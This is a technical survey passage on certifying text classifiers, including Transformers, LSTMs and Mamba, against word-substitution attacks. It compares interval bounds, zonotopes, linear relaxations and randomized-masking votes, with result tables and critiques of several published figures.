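The table gives certified accuracy for the same kind of convolutional network, with the substitution sets of Jia and colleagues:

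| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| EIBC, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| EIBC and IBP together | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The second row shows how much the vectors contribute on their own. After EIBC, one pass of ordinary training produces a network that IBP can certify on most texts, but further ordinary training lowers the certified accuracy.

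The IBP row is the fairest baseline because Wang and colleagues produced it with their own network and training settings. They also list 67.83% for Jia and colleagues' original IMDB network, but don't explain why this differs from the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported.

Some of the gain on IMDB depends on the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues keep every word that has a GloVe vector, including words with no permitted replacements. With the smaller vocabulary of Jia and colleagues, certified accuracy is 76.16% for IBP and 82.40% for the combination, so the gain falls from about 8 points to about 6.

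The choice of distance matters more. Using the maximum norm in EIBC lowers certified accuracy on IMDB from 84.78% to 60.60%, because that norm constrains only the widest coordinate of each box.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained on only some of each word's synonyms and certified against all of them. The certified accuracy of plain IBP training fell quickly as the share of synonyms used in training decreased, while EIBC followed by ordinary training was more stable. This matters because an attacker may use synonyms that are not on the defender's list.

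### Adversarial training inside the convex hull

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training instead searches for an input with a high loss and trains on it. The search may miss inputs with a higher loss, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and cannot certify the classifier's decisions.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search the convex hull of each substitution set. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the vectors of the permitted words s₁, …, s_T:

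w₁φ(s₁) + … + w_Tφ(s_T), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

A softmax produces the weights, so gradient steps can change them freely while the weighted point stays in the hull. For "good", "nice" and "fine", the hull is a triangle. The lowest score in the triangle is 0.4, at "fine", because the triangle excludes the corner (0.2, 0.2) that makes the box fail. Dong and colleagues projected GloVe vectors onto two dimensions and found that the hull covered on average 29.2% of the area of the smallest box and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball.

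Most points in the hull are still mixtures that match no word. The search therefore includes a penalty on

−Σ wⱼ ln wⱼ,

which is zero when a single word has all the weight. Without the penalty, the convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack fell from 75.7% to 61.6%.

In the main tests, an LSTM trained on IMDB with hull training had 79.0% accuracy under the genetic search, compared with 64.7% for IBP training. For convolutional networks, the figures were 78.2% and 75.0%. On SNLI, hull training's advantage was about one percentage point. All these figures come from attacks that used the same substitution sets. EIBC combined with IBP later reached 86.1% on IMDB under the genetic search, and it also provides certificates.

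The PWWS attack reduced the IBP-trained convolutional network's accuracy to 69.5%, below its certified accuracy of 74.2%. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without the language-model filter on replacements, so the attack could use words that the certificates did not cover.

Dong and colleagues also found that much of the robustness came from the word vectors. They froze the vectors from a hull-trained LSTM and trained a new LSTM on top of them in the ordinary way. It scored 73.4% after the genetic search, versus 7.9% with GloVe vectors. A convolutional network with the same LSTM vectors scored 71.9%.

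### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach limits the network's derivatives, the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduces the Growth Bound Matrix for this purpose. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the size of the derivative of output i with respect to input j, for all inputs in a chosen domain. If a replacement changes each input j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

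Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

In the toy classifier, every entry of the matrix is 1. Replacing "movie" with "film" changes two coordinates by −0.1 each, so the score can fall by at most 0.2, and it does fall by 0.2. Replacing "good" with "nice" changes the coordinates by 1 and −0.8. The score rises by 0.2, but the formula allows a fall of 1.8 because it adds the sizes of the changes regardless of whether they raise or lower the score.

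The training loss includes the sum of all the matrix entries, weighted to balance accuracy against sensitivity. For a bidirectional LSTM, each pass takes 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP training. But the matrix for this network covers only the last step in each direction, so by itself it does not limit the effect of changing an earlier word.

The 84.3% that the paper reports as "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is accuracy under PSO, an attack that takes replacement words from the HowNet dictionary. The inequality could support certificates, but the experiments measure only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Under the genetic attack, the convolutional network scored 76.6%, about the same as with IBP training (76.0%), and its clean accuracy was much higher (90.2% compared with 81.7%).

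*S-GBT* (2026) adds the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, whose entries Tᵢⱼₖ limit the second derivatives, meaning how quickly the first derivatives themselves change. Its limit on the change in output i is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

This formula cannot give a tighter guarantee than the matrix formula, although the paper presents it as tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit because M covers the derivatives throughout the domain, and adding the second sum, which is never negative, cannot lower that limit. Any benefit must therefore come from how the extra penalty affects training. The penalty has no effect on convolutional networks with ReLU, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the experiments use a smooth activation function instead.

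The headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics. This figure is again accuracy under the PSO attack, measured only on texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. It can't be certified accuracy on all texts, because that can never exceed clean accuracy, which is only 63.3% for this network. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimated accuracy under attack of 57.4% on all texts.

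The 2025 paper describes its test texts as a random sample, without saying that it excluded misclassified ones. If it included them, the estimates in the last column are the ones to compare with its results:

| Texts | Network | Matrix, under PSO | Tensor, as published | Tensor, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
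| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this basis, the tensor lowers accuracy under attack in every row. The same calculation gives the same result for the genetic and PWWS attacks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

IBP training lowered the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and that of their bag-of-words network on SNLI from 83% to 79%. Changing κ can raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, or the reverse. Data augmentation reduces clean accuracy less than IBP training does, but even with 64 variants of each training review, it left the network much less robust.

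The substitution sets may cause part of the loss of accuracy. In Jia and colleagues' counterexamples, "unthinkable" replaces "incredible", "wicked" replaces "bad" and "toughest" replaces "worst". A network that must keep its label after such swaps can make less use of the differences between the words. Dong and colleagues tested the extreme case by treating all words connected through chains of substitutions as one word. Clean and robust accuracy on IMDB were then both 71.3%. Jia and colleagues apply the language-model filter only at test time, so they train the network to be robust to some replacements that they never test.

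The IBP-trained network also underfits. It classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, while the ordinary network classified 89% of unseen reviews correctly. Making the network deeper or wider did not solve the problem, so a lack of capacity is probably not the cause. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many permitted changes may act like noise, and that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

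Loose bounds could cause underfitting by penalising the network for losses that no permitted text produces. Hull training provides a partial test, since it uses no interval bounds. Dong and colleagues report these clean accuracies:

| Texts | Network | Ordinary | IBP training | Hull training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 88.5% | 76.8% | 82.5% |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 87.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
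| SNLI | Bag of words | 80.1% | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| SNLI | Attention | 82.6% | 77.1% | 76.3% |

For the LSTM, hull training avoids about half of the loss in clean accuracy, which fits the view that intervals become especially loose over many steps. For the convolutional network it avoids very little, and on SNLI it lowers clean accuracy more than IBP training does. Hull training also reduced BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 92.2% to 77.5%, so interval bounds are not the only cause of the trade-off. The comparison is imperfect because Dong and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its robust accuracy, so the methods are not compared at equal robustness.

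Results with EIBC show that at least some of the loss was avoidable. With the same vocabulary and substitution sets as Jia and colleagues, the network trained with EIBC and IBP has a certified accuracy of 82.40%. Its clean accuracy must be at least as high, so it exceeds the 81% of the original IBP-trained network. The substitution sets can therefore account for at most about 6.6 of the 8 points originally lost with IBP training.

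## Certificates for transformers and recurrent models

Training against IBP bounds adapts a network to a loose bound. Tightening the bound instead may certify decisions of networks that were not trained for certification. IBP records only the range of each value in the network, while tighter methods also record how each value depends on the input. Xu and colleagues found that the gain from a tighter bound can be large for a Transformer.

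### What makes attention hard to bound

The central operation of a Transformer is self-attention, which combines information from all the words at each position. The network computes a query, key and value vector for each word. The score of word j for word i is the dot product of query i and key j, the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of all the value vectors.

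Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* why earlier verifiers could not handle attention. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies them by each other, because changing one word can alter queries, keys and values together. The softmax also divides one uncertain number by another. The output at each position depends on every word in the text, so changing one word affects all positions after one layer.

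Interval bounds on attention can be loose. In the softmax example from the discussion of IBP, each of three attention weights lies between 1/5 and 1/2. If all three value vectors have a 1 in some coordinate, the output in that coordinate is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. IBP treats the weights as independent, so it puts the output between 0.6 and 1.5.

### Keeping track of a shared input

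Suppose one coordinate of a query is q = 2 + e and the matching coordinate of a key is k = 2 − e, where e is an input between −1 and 1. Both q and k lie between 1 and 3, so IBP bounds their product between 1 and 9. But q is large only when k is small, and their actual product, 4 − e², lies between 3 and 4.

A zonotope preserves the dependence between q and k. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of error terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Values can share error terms, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls "common generators". When a verifier multiplies 2 + e by 2 − e, the terms 2e and −2e cancel, leaving 4 − e². A zonotope cannot contain a squared error term, so the verifier replaces −e² with −0.5 + 0.5e′, where e′ is a new error term. The product becomes 3.5 + 0.5e′, which gives the exact limits of 3 and 4.

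Weighted sums need no new error terms, but products and curved functions usually do. A deep network can therefore accumulate many error terms. Verifiers merge some of them to save time and memory, but this again loses some of the links between values.

Shared error terms also help with the softmax. If one attention weight rises, others have to fall, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that interval arithmetic loses this relation when it subtracts one weight from another. The paper's method preserves this relation by building all the weights from the same error terms.

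Linear relaxation, which CNN-Cert and POPQORN use for simpler networks, preserves the link between each value and the input by bounding the value from below and above with linear functions of the input.

### Linear bounds for each operation

Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxation to self-attention. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, their bounds on the product are

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

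xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

The first inequality holds because x − l_x and y − l_y are both nonnegative, so their product is too. The second follows in the same way from x − l_x and u_y − y. The right-hand side of the first gives a plane below the curved surface xy, and that of the second gives a plane above it.

For the query and key above, the lower plane is q + k − 1, which is always 3 because e cancels. The upper plane is 3q + k − 3 = 5 + 2e, which is at most 7. The product therefore lies between 3 and 7, while IBP gives bounds of 1 and 9.

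To bound a division x/y, the method first bounds 1/y above and below with lines, then treats the division as the product of x and 1/y. It also bounds the exponential function in the softmax with lines. As with simpler networks, the result is a linear lower bound on the margin.

#### Backward and forward passes

A backward pass starts from a late value, such as the final margin, and repeatedly replaces each number with its linear bound in terms of the previous layer until only word vectors remain. Terms can cancel, which tightens the bound. In attention, however, the pass has to track how each position depends on every other position, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

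A forward pass starts from the words and expresses each new value directly through the vectors of the words that may change. This is cheap when only one or two words change, but it gives looser bounds. Shi and colleagues use forward passes for attention and backward passes for everything else. They compared the options on small single-word tests:

| Method | Average SST radius | Time | Average Yelp radius | Time |
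|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.366 | 12.6 s | 0.599 | 12.4 s |
| Backward only | 0.439 | 178.8 s | 0.947 | 140.4 s |
| Combined | 0.439 | 24.3 s | 0.946 | 26.0 s |

The combination is almost as tight as the pure backward pass and takes less than a fifth of the time.

#### Certified radii

The main experiments used Transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch. Shi and colleagues simplified the networks' normalisation step, which made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. They let the vector of one word move within a Euclidean ball and repeated the test for every position, using ten correctly classified texts of at most 32 words for each network. The table gives the average results:

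| Texts | Layers | IBP radius | Linear-bound radius | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The last column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary, so it is only an upper limit on the safe radius. For one layer on SST, the certified radius is 69% of this limit, so the bound must be fairly tight. For three layers on Yelp, the figure is only 7%.

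Each additional layer shrinks the IBP radius by a factor of several hundred or more. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much less, but it still falls nearly sevenfold on Yelp between one layer and three. The distance to the nearest label-changing word stays about the same, which suggests that the bounds become looser with depth and that the networks do not become much more fragile. This evidence is indirect, because the distance to the nearest label-changing vector is unknown.

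The certified radius is roughly half as large when two words may be perturbed instead of one. For a three-layer model, it is 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, in texts of at most 16 words. Shi and colleagues give no upper bounds for this case because that would have required trying pairs of words from the whole vocabulary.

Certified radii can indicate which words matter to a classifier's decision, since a word should matter if a small change to its embedding could change the label. Shi and colleagues used certified radii and gradients to pick the least important word in each of 100 SST sentences, then looked up how far from neutral human annotators had rated each word, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The average was 0.01 for words chosen by certified radius and 0.40 for those chosen by gradient. In Yelp reviews, the words ranked least important by certified radius were mostly full stops and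 "the".

### Zonotopes for round regions

An ordinary zonotope fits a box well but a Euclidean ball badly, because each error term can reach its limit independently. In the toy classifier, the lowest score is 1 − √2·ε when "good" moves within a Euclidean ball and 1 − 2ε when it moves within the surrounding square. The difference grows with the number of coordinates.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multi-norm zonotope to avoid this loss. It extends the ordinary zonotope to regions defined by Euclidean distance or by the sum of the coordinate differences. The paper's verifier, DeepT, has rules for carrying such sets through dot products and the softmax. On average, it certified radii 28 times larger than those certified by the best earlier method.

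The gain cannot be that large for every network. For the one-layer networks that Shi and colleagues tested on SST, a perfect verifier could increase the average certified radius by less than half before the radius reached the nearest word that changes the label. The largest gains therefore probably come from deeper networks, where the earlier bounds were looser.

DeepT also certified Transformers against synonym replacement in long texts, even when every word could be replaced at once. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts for which checking every variant would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. These certificates are easier to interpret than a radius because they cover texts that someone could write.

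The method needs a lot of memory for networks of this size. Its code repository, *DeepT*, specifies a graphics card with at least 11 GB of memory for the faster version and 24 GB for the full set of experiments. One of its examples certifies a six-layer Transformer against a change in the word vectors.

### Tighter bounds on products

Shi and colleagues use one of two natural upper planes. The other is l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y. In the example with q and k, the two planes are 5 + 2e and 5 − 2e. The first reaches 7 at e = 1 and the second at e = −1, but the smaller of the two is never above 5.

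Taking the smaller plane gives a bent surface, and a verifier that passed on both planes at every product would soon have far too many combinations to follow. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the minimum with the ReLU function instead:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the two planes. Since αz never exceeds ReLU(z) for any α from 0 to 1, replacing the ReLU with αz gives a valid flat bound:

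(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂.

With α = 0, this is the plane of Shi and colleagues. With α = ½, the terms 2e and −2e cancel in the example, and the upper limit falls from 7 to 5, closer to the true maximum of 4. The lower bounds work the same way.

Liu and colleagues offer two ways to choose α for each product. The quick method picks 0 or 1 according to the likely error, so it would not help in the example. The slower method starts with random values and adjusts them all by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the final margin. It stops as soon as the bound is above zero, since any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound proof. In one case where Shi and colleagues' method failed, the slower method found a proof after about 800 steps.

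The experiments covered Transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. In each of 1,400 tasks, the embedding of one word could move, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. For one layer, the new methods did little better than the old one. For six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large as the old method's with the quick rule and up to 3.6 times as large with the gradient steps. For TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. The gradient version did worse than the old method in one task, and the quick rule did worse in a few.

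The table gives the average time per task for SST on two graphics cards:

| Network | Shi and colleagues | Quick rule | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.7 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 973.5 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281.1 s |

Liu and colleagues compare their methods only with that of Shi and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the methods also improve on DeepT. They acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with regions like the boxes of Casadio and colleagues.

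### How small the certified Transformers are

These Transformers are far smaller than the language models in everyday use. The largest one Liu and colleagues tested has six layers of width 512. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, which has twelve layers and 110 million parameters, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly. Chatbots run on models with billions of parameters and process thousands of words at a time. These experiments do not show that linear bounds or zonotopes would certify any useful region for such a model. Methods based on voting scale further because they use only the model's outputs.

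The certificates are also limited to changes that keep the number of words the same. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) also addresses insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring words. An earlier verifier, ARC, could handle such changes only in models that read word by word. The paper extends this approach to a one-layer Transformer by treating it as a two-layer recurrent network.

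### Recurrent and state-space models

The gates in LSTMs and GRUs multiply two uncertain values, as attention does. *RNN-Guard* (2023) propagates zonotopes through these networks and bounds each product with two planes, much as Shi and colleagues do for queries and keys. Cert-RNN, a verifier by Du, Ji and colleagues, also uses planes and gives tighter bounds than POPQORN in less time.

Long texts remain a further difficulty. Xie and Alanwar ask when IBP remains useful however long the text is. They concentrate on state-space models such as Mamba, which summarise everything read so far in a state of fixed size. Each number h in the state follows the rule

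new h = a · h + u,

where a is a factor between 0 and 1 and u depends on the latest words.

#### When boxes stay exact

If a = 0.5 and u can take any value between −1 and 1, the half-width of the IBP interval starts at zero, grows to 1 after one word, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and approaches 2. The true state reaches the ends of the interval when u is 1 at every step or −1 at every step, so the IBP bounds in this example are exact for a text of any length.

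Xie and Alanwar prove this for all updates in which each number has its own non-negative factor. For fixed factors, the general condition is that IBP gives the same widths whether it takes absolute values before or after multiplying the steps together. The result assumes that the limits on a and u are given. The loose bounds for the Mamba networks described earlier came from calculating those limits.

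#### When boxes grow although the state shrinks

Some state-space models rotate pairs of numbers in the state, which causes the wrapping effect described earlier. Bounding each pair with a disk avoids this effect, because a disk does not change shape when it rotates. In the earlier example, the limit computed with disks never exceeds 4.7ε, which is also the limit on the true state.

The choice of shape made the same difference in two trained networks that rotate their state. With boxes, the limits overflowed the computer's number format on almost every text once 1,024 words preceded the review. With disks, the limits stayed about equally loose at every length, and the method certified 89% of the reviews for one network and 93.5% for the other, even when the preceding text was infinitely long. This test let each coordinate of the vectors change by only 10⁻⁸, far too little to reach another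 word.

IBP also gives loose bounds for LSTMs and GRUs, even without a simple rotation. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM in which the effect of any input change dies out. However small the changes are, the IBP interval for its output still grows to a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2. In trained LSTMs and GRUs, the typical growth rate of the intervals was between about 17% and 130% per word.

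Zonotopes worked better in these networks for words far from the end of the text. With up to 2,048 error terms, the certified radius for a word 128 steps from the end was usually at least a tenth of the radius for a word next to the end. For LSTMs, this held up to 512 steps. For GRUs at 1,024 steps, the radius was below a tenth for every text, but still positive. A linear-bound method also avoided the collapse at 64 steps, but took almost three minutes per bound.

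Methods that usually give tighter bounds do not always certify more inputs. Xie and Alanwar trained Mamba and similar networks with IBP. On these networks, a method that mixes intervals and linear bounds certified 9% to 48% of reviews against synonym replacement. Their own version of plain IBP certified 38.5% to 59% because it computed tighter bounds inside the network.

#### Certificates against synonym replacement

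Xie and Alanwar had to change the training method to certify robustness to synonym replacement in texts of any length. Their first IBP-trained Mamba networks lost their certificates when an endless text preceded the review, mostly because some numbers in the state were multiplied at each word by a factor a very close to 1. In Mamba, each word also adds very little to such a number. If a is 0.9999, the interval reaches only about 5% of its final width after 512 words, the length of the longest training text. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the state change more slowly, without making the network robust on longer texts.

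The improved method adds a loss that covers any number of repetitions of a preceding passage and limits how long the state can retain information. The results are for IMDB reviews, with synonym replacement allowed in both the review and the passage. A simplified GRU reached 83.7% clean accuracy. For 72.2% of the reviews, its label was correct and no combination of replacements and repetitions could change it. Without a preceding passage, this share was about 75%. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates under repetition, but its clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

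These certificates depend on the networks forgetting earlier text. When 4,096 neutral words follow the review, the state contains no detectable trace of it. The certificates also cover only the particular passage that repeats. When Xie and Alanwar allowed any preceding text made from a single neutral word, they certified 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for the simplified GRU. When the text could use 8 different words, they certified none. All these networks have two layers of width 64, so they are also tiny by current standards.

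### Certifying what an attention head does

Bounds on attention weights are also useful for testing claims about how a model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify what the parts of a network do, usually by examining one input at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a finding holds for every vector in a region around the input. They study attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer, and one of their tests is whether a head always gives its largest weight to the same word.

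Knowing that the weights add up to 1 can decide such a question. In one of their examples, the first weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these limits allow the first two weights to be equal. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first word has the largest.

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Earlier research had found that both heads attend to repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head showed the expected behaviour in all 60 and the other in 36. When every coordinate could change by 0.0005, the first head's largest weight provably stayed on the same word in all 60 sentences, and the second head's in one. At 0.001, the first head's figure fell to 95% and the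 second's to zero. At 0.002, the test certified neither head on any sentence.

Deeper layers are harder to certify, and their guarantees are weaker. In the second layer of GPT-2 small, the method certified 47.9% of cases, while a search found no counterexample in 78.1%. For the 355-million-parameter version, the figures were 41.1% and 90.9%, and each input took about 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but beyond the first layer they estimate part of the error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor. The search found no counterexample to 450 tested cases, which supports the estimate but does not prove it.

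The regions are also too small to contain any other wording. By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 covers 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built zonotopes up to 3,500 times as wide, each around a set of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. Two heads of BERT-tiny passed every test in the small regions. In the larger ones, the first head provably kept enough weight on the chosen words in 71% of cases for each of three paraphrase sets, while the second did so in 14% to 71% of cases, depending on the set.

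## Certificates from votes over randomly masked texts

Most of the certificates described so far need a calculation through every layer of the network, which has limited them to small models. Randomized smoothing, a method first developed for images, uses only the labels a model returns, so it also works for large models and for models behind an online service. It alters the text at random many times, classifies each altered copy and returns the label with the most votes. If the majority is large enough, no permitted change to the text can overturn it.

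The certificate applies only to this voting classifier. The base classifier, which labels the individual masked copies, may still change its label when a single word changes. Users who want the guarantee must therefore use the vote for every decision.

The certificate also holds only with a stated statistical confidence. Let p be the share of all possible altered copies that receive the winning label. There are usually too many to classify, so a program classifies a random sample and calculates a lower limit on p that is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If all 5,000 copies in a sample receive the same label, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 0.9994.

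### The masking certificate

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which keeps k of a text's n words, chosen at random, and replaces each of the others with a mask symbol. The base classifier is usually RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was also pretrained to fill in masked words. RanMASK trains the classifier further on masked texts.

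Suppose that an attacker changes r words, and apply the same mask to the original and the altered text. If the mask hides all r changed words, the two copies are identical and receive the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed word can change their vote. Of the C(n, k) ways to choose the visible words, C(n − r, k) avoid every changed word. The share of copies that show a changed word is therefore

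Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

The attack can lower p by at most Δ, so the label keeps its majority if

p − Δ > 1/2.

In a 100-word text with 10 words visible and 5 changed, about 58.4% of the masks hide all five changed words, so Δ is about 0.416 and p must exceed about 0.916. Establishing this with 95% confidence from 5,000 copies requires about 4,615 votes for the label.

The argument holds whatever the new words are, including synonyms, misspellings and nonsense, so the method needs no substitution sets. However, it can certify only a small number of changes. With one changed word, Δ is k/n, so a certificate is possible only if the masks hide more than half of the text. Even with a unanimous vote, the method can certify at most three changes when the masks hide 80% of the words, six at 90% and 13 at 95%, however long the text is.

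The same idea works for other tasks. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank texts.

### A sharper bound that loses the guarantee

Subtracting the whole of Δ allows for the worst case, in which every copy that shows a changed word used to vote for the winning label and no longer does. But some of these copies may have voted for another label from the start, and the attack cannot take away votes that the label never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply Δ by a factor β, which is the share of these copies that voted for the winning label before the attack. The condition becomes

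p − βΔ > 1/2.

This bound is valid if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by choosing the changed positions at random and averaging the results. The average nearly equaled p, so they use p in place of β. In the example with 100 words, using p lowers the required vote share from 0.916 to 0.857.

An attacker doesn't choose positions at random, however, and the toy classifier shows how the estimate can fail. Let a hidden word count as (0, 0), and take a seven-word review in which five words are "good", "nice" or "fine" and the other two are "the" and "movie". If each copy shows one word, five of the seven copies are positive, so p = 5/7. For two changed words, Δ = 2/7, and the estimated bound is

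5/7 − (5/7)(2/7) = 25/49 ≈ 0.51.

This is above one half, so the method issues a certificate for two changes. But suppose the attacker misspells two of the words of praise, and the classifier does not recognise them and treats them as (0, 0). Only three of the seven copies are now positive, and the label changes. The true β for these two positions is 1, which gives a bound of 3/7 and no certificate.

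RanMASK's published certificates are therefore estimates, not guarantees. Setting β to 1 restores the guarantee but certifies some texts against fewer changes.

The published numbers of changes also appear to be one too high. The table gives results for 1,000 texts from each collection, with 1,000 copies for the prediction and another 5,000 for the certificate. The median is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the texts have a certificate.

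| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News published median | SST accuracy | SST published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A median of one is impossible when the masks hide only 40% of the words, because a single changed word is then visible in 60% of the copies and even a unanimous vote gives a bound of 0.4. A possible explanation for this figure is that the paper's pseudocode increases the number of changes until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed.

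A separate experiment fits this explanation. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on AG News in *CERT-ED* and obtained medians of two with 80% of the words hidden and four with 90%, each one below the published figure. *MaskPure* (2024), a related method that also uses p in place of β, reports a median of one with only 10% of the words hidden, which the formula cannot support either.

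### Votes over known synonyms

If the possible replacements are known in advance, a vote can cover changes to every word at once. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random instead of hiding them. Besides its substitution set, each word has a sampling set of up to 100 words, from which the method draws replacements. Two synonyms with nearly the same sampling set produce nearly the same altered copies, so swapping one for the other hardly affects the vote.

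For each word i in the text, let qᵢ be the smallest share of its sampling set that also belongs to the sampling set of a permitted substitute. Multiplying these shares gives the smallest proportion of copies that the original text must have in common with any permitted variant. The vote share of any label can therefore change by at most

Q = 1 − q₁q₂ … qₙ.

In the worst case, the winning label loses Q and the runner-up gains Q, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 2Q. For example, if ten words each have 95% overlap and the others have complete overlap, then Q = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, and the lead must exceed 0.80. With two labels, the winner needs more than 90% of the votes. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound can be derived from the vote shares alone.

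SAFER builds its sampling sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain links at most 100 words, they all share one sampling set, so swapping one for another does not change the vote. This amounts to merging the linked words, a step that Jia and colleagues rejected. When more than 100 words are linked, SAFER limits the merging by using only the nearest 100.

The size of this limit determines how much accuracy the method gives up. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the results were as follows:

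| Largest sampling set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small sets overlap too little to give many certificates, while very large ones include words with quite different meanings.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a network with the IBP method of Jia and colleagues. Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 79.74%, compared with 81.16% for SAFER. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, IBP reached 14.00% and SAFER 24.92%. With BERT as the base classifier, SAFER reached 87.35% on IMDB, even though every word could change at once. Each certificate used 5,000 copies and held with 99% confidence. To allow for sampling error at that confidence, the winning label in a two-label vote must lead by about 0.046 more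 than it otherwise would.

SAFER and RanMASK cover different neighbourhoods, so their results are hard to compare. SAFER's certificate allows changes at every position but only to listed words, so it doesn't cover even one substitution of a misspelling or unlisted synonym. RanMASK's certificate covers substitutions of any word at a few positions.

### Why votes can look too robust

Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods by attacking them, and their comparison shows that accuracy under attack can be misleading. They ran TextFooler on AG News against two versions of each classifier, one that counts votes and one that averages the base classifier's scores for each label. An ordinary BERT classifier had an accuracy of 5.6% under the same attack.

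| Classifier | Counting votes | Averaging scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 51.9% | 47.3% |

TextFooler's greedy search relies on small drops in the classifier's confidence. When nearly all masked copies vote the same way, a small change in the scores doesn't alter the vote count, so it gives the search no guidance. When RanMASK counts votes and hides 5% of the words, it does well against this search, although its formula cannot certify even one change. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging scores instead when comparing defences.

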